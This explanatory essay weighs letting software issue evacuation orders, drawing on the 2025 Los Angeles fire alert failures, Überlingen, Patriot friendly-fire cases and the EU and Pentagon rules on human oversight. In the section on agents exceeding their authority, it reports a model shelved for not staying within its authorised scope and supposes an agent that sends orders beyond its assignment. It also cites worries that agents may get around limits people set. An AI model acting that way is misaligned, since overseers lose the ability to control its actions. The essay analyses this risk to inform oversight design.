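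The survey should also describe the actual system. People asked "Would you trust AI to make life-and-death decisions?" will probably imagine different machines. For the fallback order described earlier, the county could ask: "If the duty officer has not responded by the last safe moment, should software send the evacuation order that officials have already prepared for your zone?" It should then reverse the question and ask whether residents would rather receive no order until a person could be reached, even if that left too little time to get out.

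## Investigations of wrong, late and unauthorised actions

In that survey question, residents choose between an automatic order that might be wrong and an order that might come too late. Los Angeles County had both failures within three days in January 2025. On the night of 7 January, the Eaton fire burned into Altadena, and the county did not order people in the west of the town to leave until hours after the first reports of fire there. On 9 January, a warning meant for a few suburbs went out across the whole county of ten million people.

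Fire commanders chose the zones and ordinary alerting software sent the messages, so AI made neither decision. Investigators have since established when many of the steps happened, so we can ask which ones an automatic system would have improved.

### Four and a half hours in western Altadena

Los Angeles County's Board of Supervisors hired a consultancy, the McChrystal Group, to review the alerts, and the county published the group's account of the night. High winds grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., so commanders could no longer watch the fire from above. The fire spread east at first. Commanders issued the first evacuation orders at 7:26 p.m. and had added 27 more zones by 10:30, but none of them were in western Altadena, the area west of Lake Avenue.

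| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10:22 p.m. | Radio calls report fire spreading west towards Lake Avenue |
| 10:50 p.m. | Reports of fire west of Lake Avenue begin |
| 12:55 a.m. | First confirmed building fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | A field crew radios that the front is moving west, and commanders hear it |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Commanders tell the alert office to send orders |
| 3:25 a.m. | The orders go out |
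| About 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

The Los Angeles Times reported the radio calls from a timeline by the Fire Safety Research Institute. The institute's full investigation for the state governor explains part of the delay. A paramedic squad in western Altadena saw embers falling "like snow" and buildings on fire more than three hours before the first alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026). Nobody had assigned the squad to the Eaton fire, so its report never reached the commanders. Sheriff's deputies were already going door to door telling people to leave.

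The order came 275 minutes after the 10:50 reports. For the first 208 minutes, commanders did not recognise that the fire was moving west. They then took about 42 minutes to decide, and staff took another 25 to relay and send the alert. Software that sent alerts instantly would have saved at most 25 minutes, less than a tenth of the delay.

Some officials deny any delay. The county fire department commissioned a second consultancy, Citygate, which concluded that commanders had not delayed the orders. The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) points out that the orders went out nearly two hours before the main front crossed Lake Avenue, but windblown embers had set a building alight there two and a half hours before the orders.

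According to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026), state auditors found that nine zones in western Altadena got their phone alerts only when fire was within half a mile or already inside the zone. The auditors counted any fire, not just the main front, which is a better test of a warning because embers can kill people before the front arrives. All but one of the fire's 19 deaths were in western Altadena. An automatic planner triggered by the predicted arrival of the main front could have issued the order just as late and recorded it as on time.

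The McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) gives the 10:50 reports less weight because none of the addresses in those emergency calls appears in the state's damage inspections. Those inspections record damaged buildings, so a burning hedge might not appear in them. Field staff also recalled suggesting a wider evacuation shortly before midnight, but command staff did not remember this. Citygate later found a text message showing that the disputed late-evening communications concerned Sierra Madre, another town, and its investigation prompted an amendment to the review. A log of what each person told the system, and when, would have made this dispute easier to settle.

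### A correct alert that went to the wrong people

The false alert began as an evacuation warning that county staff wrote at 3:56 p.m. on 9 January for people near the Kenneth fire, on the county's western edge. Staff selected the right zones in software made by Genasys. The software should have passed the outline of those zones to the federal channel that relays alerts to phones, but the outline never arrived, so the alert went to the whole county.

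The message gave an evacuation warning "for your area" without naming the area. Staff cancelled it after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, according to Robert Garcia's office's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). Genasys blamed a network disruption, but its engineers could not reproduce the error. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress it knew of no obvious sign of trouble on the screen while staff were preparing the alert.

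Human review could not have caught this mistake, because the plan on the screen was correct and checking the chosen zones does not reveal what the software transmits. The only people who could have stopped the alert saw nothing wrong on their display.

Genasys has since added a warning when an alert is about to go to the whole county. That would catch a repeat of this error, but not an outline that covers six zones instead of three, and it works only if someone is there to read it. A stronger check would read the outline back from the federal channel and block the alert if it differed from the approved one. The system would then have to notify a person immediately, because a blocked alert leaves people near the fire unwarned.

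The opposite error also happened in central Altadena, where one zone was on the county's list of areas under evacuation orders but never received the phone alert. The county blamed a system issue. Three zones near the Palisades fire also received no order by phone. The auditors recommended that the state's emergency office use a second source to confirm that local agencies have sent their alerts, according to CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires*.

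Fear of alerting the wrong people can stop officials from warning those in danger. During fires in Sonoma County, California, officials sent no phone alerts through the federal system because they worried that people outside the danger area would receive them and block the roads. Two dozen people died, ProPublica reports. In Los Angeles, officials did not interrupt television and radio with evacuation orders, partly because broadcasts can't target an area and might cause panic. A false alert can therefore make officials slower to warn people in a later fire, as well as making residents slower to leave.

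### What automation would have changed

If Los Angeles County had let software choose the zones and send the orders without human review, the effect would have differed from failure to failure.

| Failure | Likely effect of automation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes to relay and send the order | Mostly removed | No handover between offices |
| About 42 minutes to decide | Reduced | Officials could set the threshold in advance |
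| Paramedics' report did not reach command | Kept, unless the software received every agency's reports | It can't use a report that nobody sends it |
| No view from aircraft | Kept | Satellites could fill only part of the gap |
| A zone received no alert | Kept, and harder to notice | Nobody would be expecting a particular list of zones |
| The outline of the area went missing | Enlarged | The same fault could affect several alerts before anyone cancelled them |

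The third row matters most, because most of the delay came before commanders recognised the threat. Software connected to every emergency call and radio report might have detected the westward spread by 11 p.m. It would also have received duplicate calls, wrong addresses and reports of smoke from miles away. Officials would have to decide how many unconfirmed reports justify waking a neighbourhood, and they could do so in advance.

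Training a model on past fires might not have helped, because the model could easily have given western Altadena a low risk. The state's maps did not show Altadena as a high-hazard area before the Eaton fire, and land west of Eaton Canyon had not burned since the 1930s. Commanders also relied on experience, using strategies that Citygate said "had been successful in the past".

Western Altadena is a historically Black neighbourhood, and California's attorney general opened a civil rights investigation into the emergency response in February 2026. Citygate found no evidence of bias in the evacuation decisions. Software that acts alone would need the same scrutiny, with warning times compared by neighbourhood.

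People also had trouble with their existing tools. The county signed its expanded contract with Genasys in November 2024, and only four staff members had been trained on the new software when the fires began, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2025). The McChrystal review called the process for turning an evacuation decision into a public alert slow and convoluted. The county could simplify that process and train more staff without giving software any authority to act.

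The fire department says it has begun using satellite fire detection and is testing a second satellite service that can track embers when aircraft can't fly. It also supports assigning a specialist to gather information during difficult fires. These changes address the longest part of the delay, though the auditors found that agencies had still not carried out several recommendations from earlier reviews.

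### Überlingen and two conflicting instructions

The McChrystal review also called for clearer rules about who decides on evacuation orders. Uncertainty about authority is more dangerous when one party is a machine, as the mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 showed.

A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft, both fitted with an automatic collision warning system (TCAS), were flying towards the same point at the same height. The two units communicate so that when one instructs its crew to climb, the other instructs its crew to descend. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report.

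The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people aboard.

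Either the TCAS instructions or the controller's instruction alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended below the Boeing, which would have stayed level. The controller couldn't see the TCAS instructions on his screen, so he didn't know he was contradicting them.

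Other safeguards had already failed. The controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert on his display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to telephone him, but couldn't get through.

The BFU also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Once a crew reports doing so, the controller stops directing that aircraft until the conflict is over.

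That rule gives the machine priority because, when aircraft are at risk of colliding, TCAS coordinates both of them and has more current information than the controller's radar picture. Software that plans an evacuation using last week's road map has no such advantage over an officer who has just learned that a bridge is down.

The fallback order for Zone 7 in the hypothetical county could cause the same kind of conflict, even though it is meant to go out only if the duty officer hasn't acted. If she sends residents west by radio at 2:43 and the software has no record of it, it will send them east at 2:44, and residents following different orders may meet on the same road. The county would need one record of active orders that both the officer and the software can check. The crews and controller in the Überlingen collision had no such shared record.

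### Patriot missiles and a minute to decide

Clear authority doesn't help much when the person who holds it has no time to use it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, and both crew members were killed. The second, ten days later, was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

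In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the first loss. The Patriot system had classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. It sent an electronic request for identification and got no valid reply. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The classification was too broad because it covered many kinds of missile from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to use. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. Their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could learn less from other units. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

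The crew had formal control, but they had little independent information for judging the machine's label. A minute of review, like the county officer's sixty-second countdown, adds little when the reviewer has so little to check the label against.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that there had been roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that recognised every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile would raise four false alarms for every correct one, so 80 per cent of its alarms would be wrong. A test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft would not reveal this problem, because only about 0.1 per cent of the system's alarms would be wrong.

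The board found that the Patriots operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator control, while the British inquiry recommended changes to the classification criteria and firing rules. Waiting could kill the crew of a battery under real missile attack. Holding fire may still be the better default when nobody has time to check and friendly aircraft vastly outnumber missiles, but the evacuation planner has no default as safe as that.

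### What accident reports leave out

Investigations rarely include a figure like the ratio of flights to missiles, because they begin with something that went wrong and seldom record how often the system worked. Even if most reports on failed evacuations cite poor training, it may be just as common in evacuations that succeeded. ProPublica found completed reviews for 11 of 15 major disasters, and nine of those reviews listed poor training or planning in sending alerts as a key problem. That is good reason to train staff, but it doesn't show how likely an untrained office is to fail.

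The list of failures varies between accounts. In April 2025 the county told Congress that it had issued dozens of phone alerts in January "without incident", apart from the county-wide one. The state auditors later found four zones that had never received an evacuation order by phone. The McChrystal review left out the county-wide alert. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reports one official's explanation that the review covered only the Eaton and Palisades fires.

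California's emergency office has completed six after-action reports since 2017, out of more than 100 it was supposed to write, according to LAist. The completed reports are not a random sample. After a fire, investigators also know where it went, so the important radio call is easier for them to pick out than it was for people at the time.

Investigators can still identify failures that no benchmark includes, such as a correct outline that is lost before it reaches the phone network. The county could add these faults to its drills to measure a failure rate, which it can't get from a single accident.

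### When an agent exceeds its authority

In all these accidents, the machines stayed within the tasks people had given them, but an AI agent may go beyond its task. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Any agent with access to sirens would also have to stay within its authorised scope, although the tests were not about maps or evacuations.

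Unlike a wrong map, this failure can happen when every fact is right. Suppose the county authorises an agent to draft an order for Zone 7, and it also sends one to Zone 9. If the fire then reaches Zone 9, the order would pass a test of accuracy, even though it shows that the agent's written permissions don't determine what it will do.

It also undermines the calculations about human review, which assume that every order reaches the reviewer. If a tenth of wrong orders bypass the duty officer and she catches 60 per cent of the rest, she stops only 54 per cent overall, although she would still catch 60 per cent in drills. The possible loss is also harder to estimate, because it no longer depends only on the task the county assigned.

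People sometimes do good by acting without approval. The Fire Safety Research Institute found that some personnel at the Palisades fire lost confidence in their commanders and had to act without their approval. Giving a capable AI agent the same freedom would be riskier. A firefighter acts on one street, can usually see what is happening there and must answer for it afterwards, while an agent connected to the alert system could reach ten million phones before anyone knew it had acted.

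The county should therefore measure breaches of authority separately from errors, and count them even when the result is good. It should also count how often the agent had a reason to overstep, such as when it couldn't finish its task with the permissions it had. If an agent oversteps in 5 of 1,000 test runs, and all five are among the 50 runs that gave it a reason to, its breach rate is 0.5 per cent overall but 10 per cent when it has a reason. The higher rate is the one that matters, because fires often give the agent a reason to overstep, as roads close and officers stop answering.

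It would take about 3,000 of these occasions without the agent overstepping to show that it oversteps on fewer than one in 1,000, so the county would also need technical limits on what the agent can access. The agent should still be able to report danger outside its assigned zones, because the paramedics' sighting in Altadena was useful only if it reached someone who could order an evacuation.

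## Laws that require a human decision and the arguments for keeping one

A county that has tested its software and limited what the software can reach must still check whether the law lets it remove the duty officer from the decision. EU law and US military policy rarely require a person to approve each action. More often, they require that a person be able to step in or that senior officials have approved the design. Many people also believe that a human should make some decisions however reliable machines become. Better test results can't settle whether they are right, because their belief concerns who is accountable for a decision, who can challenge it and who has the right to make it.

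### What three sets of rules demand

Some safety laws, such as Britain's "careful and competent" standard for self-driving cars, set a level of performance and leave the decision to the machine. Three others deal with the human role directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about individuals. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select and attack targets.

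| Rule | Must a person approve each action? | What else it demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for remote biometric identification | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In effect yes, for some weighty decisions about individuals, unless an exception applies | Safeguards for people whose cases fall under an exception |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and review by senior officials |

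The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. A supplier must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, override or reverse it, and halt the system "in a safe state". The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 14 has no such approval rule for sending ambulances.

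Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Public authorities that already have such systems by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

GDPR Article 22 comes closest to a general right to a human decision. As adopted in 2016, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An order to evacuate all of Zone 7, based on a fire outline and a road map, uses no data about any individual and probably falls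 outside the article. If the software used medical records to decide whom a bus should collect first, the article could apply. The county would then have to qualify for an exception or have a person actually make the choice.

The Pentagon first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said that the 2023 version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". According to Army Recognition, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless it qualifies for an exemption. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation. For a weapon that has to respond within seconds, it could mean that a commander decides whether to switch on the automatic mode but does not approve individual shots.

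That text may already be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, so the 2023 wording needs checking before anyone relies on it. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, because the important choices may happen in software outside the missile.

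### Whether the AI Act covers an evacuation order

Suppose the county were in the EU. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include AI that evaluates emergency calls or dispatches emergency services, and AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water. Neither entry mentions evacuation orders or flood barriers.

The wildfire examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software as high-risk if it predicts a fire's path and then dispatches crews or clearly recommends where staff should go, even if it only supports the people who decide. Software that uses wind, temperature and vegetation to model how a fire will spread is not high-risk, because it doesn't decide where to send anyone.

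On that reading, the county's 2:14 forecast falls outside the high-risk rules if it stands alone. The 2:16 recommendation is harder to classify. Read literally, the rules might not cover a product that only chose zones and alerted phones, because telling residents to leave doesn't dispatch a fire engine. But the Commission suggests that "emergency first response services" may include organisations that carry out evacuations. If the software also sent buses or police officers to Zone 7, it would almost certainly be high-risk.

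A supplier couldn't avoid the rules by selling the forecaster, the zone planner and the dispatcher as three products. Under its draft guidelines, the Commission would judge linked components, explicitly including AI agents, by the purpose they serve together. Since an evacuation usually involves sending responders, the county should assume that the rules cover its planner, though the final guidelines could define their scope differently.

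The draft also applies to the tasks that emergency staff said they would hand over to AI. Under the draft, transcribing a panicked caller is not high-risk, but flagging which waiting calls are life-threatening is high-risk, even when the call-taker decides which to answer first.

Annex III may not cover AI that operates flood defences, such as a system that closes a storm surge barrier. The Commission counts AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic as high-risk, along with AI that uses water levels to manage locks for road traffic. But it takes "supply of water" to mean drinking water and sewage, and it excludes waterways from "road traffic". To count as high-risk, a system must also have an operator that its government has designated as critical. Product-safety rules might still apply to the barrier's machinery.

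### What Article 14 would mean for the duty officer

If the planner is high-risk, Article 14 makes some ways of removing the officer's approval hard to defend, though it doesn't require her to approve each order.

The sixty-second countdown formally lets her override the software. But Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably conclude that a veto she has no time to use isn't effective oversight. Reading the log after the order has gone out is an even weaker form of oversight.

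The fallback order for Zone 7 fits the article better because it gives the officer half an hour to act first. The software's possible actions would also be easier to explain to her, since it can send only one prepared order.

The stop button is more of a problem, because people go unwarned if evacuation software halts during a fire. To reach anything like a "safe state", the county would have to set up the stop button to trigger something else, such as an alarm to a second officer who has the prepared order in front of her. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it.

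### Objections that better evidence could remove

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people cede to an AI agent, the greater the risk to people. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claims under 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how more autonomy would affect each value. On safety, they worry that steps that look harmless separately may combine to do harm, and that an agent may create a process that gets around a limit people have set.

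They conclude that full autonomy has many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. Their method can identify possible failures, but it doesn't measure how often they happen or how many a human reviewer would stop. Review can also cause harm through delay, so having a person approve each order doesn't always reduce total risk, even when the agent poses more risk.

Mitchell and colleagues' argument is also narrower than their paper's title suggests. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. The Maeslant barrier's software can't do that, and neither could the fallback for Zone 7, although both act without approval. An agent that writes new programs to analyse a fire comes much closer to their definition, even if it only produces a map. Their argument is a good reason to keep whatever sounds the sirens simple and to give the code-writing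 agent no access to it.

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. People caught it because they had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had little time and little other information to consult.

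Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons in its 2026 dispute with the US government also centred on reliability. The company would not let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. It accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. It offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. A good enough record would remove an objection based on reliability alone, but not one based on the view that a machine should never decide to kill.

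The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). Government lawyers added that Anthropic's restrictions left the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable systems during operations. Anthropic's objection to surveillance concerned people's rights, so improving accuracy would not resolve it.

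On 27 August a federal judge in California blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, calling it "illegal and baseless". On 25 September, however, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The two cases rest on different statutes, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion article that draws on Bloomberg Law. Both concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither settles whether an AI system is reliable enough to choose targets.

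A county emergency office could face a smaller version of the same dispute. If its supplier's terms forbid sending public orders without human approval, or the supplier's model won't draft them, the county needs to find out before fire season.

### The case for a human however reliable the machine

The argument that doesn't depend on error rates goes roughly like this:

1. Someone must be answerable for a decision that can kill people.
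2. The people affected must be able to contest it.
3. Choosing whose land floods or whose road closes is a political judgement.
4. Software can't be answerable, hear an objection or hold political authority, so a person must make each such decision.

The first three premises are plausible, and most of the objections are to the step from them to the fourth. That step assumes that a rule requiring a person's approval will provide the answerability, the hearing or the political authority that the first three premises require.

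Critics of oversight rules reply that reviewers miss many errors, and that the rule can then make a bad system look acceptable. Suppose a county would not buy a software planner that is wrong 15 per cent of the time, but agrees to buy this one because an officer will check every order. If she catches a tenth of the errors, 13.5 per cent of the software's recommendations still go out wrong. The county has then bought a system it would otherwise have rejected, and it can cite the officer's review when someone complains.

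EU law partly guards against this. Under the European Commission's draft, a supplier can't make a high-risk system "low risk" simply by requiring human involvement, and oversight under Article 14 is in addition to the Act's other safety requirements. But the draft also exempts a tool that interprets weather data to help officials position firefighters before an emergency, because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its work. If they approve nearly everything, their review has very little effect, yet the tool still avoids the stricter rules.

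### Who answers for a wrong order

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, agree that somebody must be accountable when an AI agent does harm. They argue that a system's "decision" always follows objectives, limits and permissions that people chose, and that blaming its "autonomous behaviour" hides those people. Finding them is difficult because no single person controls the whole chain, agents act faster than people can intervene, and the law was written for decisions that humans make one after another. The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

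If the officer had to approve every order, investigators would have someone to hold responsible, but it might be the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, she compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because that person may take most of the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails. An officer who had sixty seconds to decide and a road map she couldn't check could take the blame this way. Her approval would also draw attention away from whoever set the countdown and whoever let the map go out of date.

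Elish's account is an argument against the idea that having a human approver is enough for accountability. It doesn't weaken the demand for someone answerable, but it suggests that people should answer for what they had the time, information and power to change. In the county, the supplier might be responsible for a software fault, the director of the emergency office for the countdown and the staffing, and the officer for ignoring a deputy who told her the bridge was down.

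The Pentagon's directive similarly spreads responsibility. Commanders who authorise the use of an autonomous weapon and the people who operate it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The county's director could likewise sign the standing order for Zone 7 and take responsibility for it each time the software sends it.

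Even when many people share responsibility for a decision, there may be nobody to compensate residents. The director may have retired by the time of the fire, and the supplier's contract may limit its liability to the price of the software. The county would have to require each new director to review and re-sign the order, and specify in the contract who compensates residents. Having a human approve the decision doesn't solve the compensation problem either, because a duty officer can't pay for the damage to a burned street.

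### Contesting an order that takes effect in minutes

When the order reaches the county's phones at 2:19, the family in Zone 9 can't appeal it. They would have been in the same position if the officer had approved it at 2:18, because she would not have heard from them. Article 14 doesn't help the family either, because it gives powers only to the people who oversee the system.

The right to contest an order has to operate before the fire or after it. Beforehand, the county can publish the prepared orders and hold a hearing where Zone 8 residents can object to leaving last. Afterwards, residents need the reasons for the order, the log behind it, and an official who can correct the rules or pay compensation. Upholding these rights takes people quite a lot of time, but it doesn't require anyone to approve orders while the fire is moving.

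The harm done by delay is a strong argument against requiring a hearing, or even a careful review, before every order, but only when time is short. If a river authority expects a flood crest in four days and plans to flood farmland to spare a town, it has time to hear from the farmers, and an official has time to change the plan. Urgency would not excuse letting software open the gates without asking the farmers.

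Even in a fast-moving fire, a resident who calls to object to an order may have information that the software lacks, such as that the eastern bridge is blocked. Someone has to be able to take that call and change the route, so the officer should stay on duty even if orders no longer require her approval.

### Choosing whose road closes

The political premise is the hardest to address with evidence, because some choices between plans have no correct answer against which to measure a system's reliability. Suppose one plan exposes 3,000 people in Zone 9 to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each. Another keeps their road clear by holding back 600 people in a hamlet, who each face a 1 in 250 chance. The expected number of deaths is 3 under the first plan and 2.4 under the second. The second plan is therefore better if the aim is to minimise expected deaths, although each person in the hamlet faces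 four times the risk. If nobody may face more than a 1 in 500 chance of death, only the first plan is acceptable.

Software can apply either rule without error. If the county never chooses one, the rule will depend on a setting an engineer at the supplier picked, probably without thinking of the hamlet.

Setting the values in advance answers much of this premise, because the judgement can be political without anyone having to make it at 2:18. The duty officer is an unelected employee with two minutes to decide, so her choice has little more democratic authority than the software's. A rule has much more if a county board debates it in public, hears from the hamlet and votes on it. Similarly, the Maeslant barrier's software applies a closing level that officials set long before any storm.

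A vote can still produce an unfair rule. The hamlet has 1 per cent of the county's 60,000 people, and everyone else could outvote it to adopt a rule that always puts the risk there. A cap on the risk to any one person would protect the hamlet better than a seat at the hearing, provided the board can't suspend the cap whenever it is inconvenient.

Values set in advance also cover only the trade-offs that somebody foresaw. A fire might cut the hamlet's only road and leave every remaining plan above the cap. If the fire is slow, the software can refer the choice to the officer, who then makes the political judgement after all. If it is fast, nobody may have time, so the board also has to choose a default in advance, such as first warning the people whom the fire will reach soonest. That default will sometimes be wrong, and the board members who voted for it should explain it to the families.
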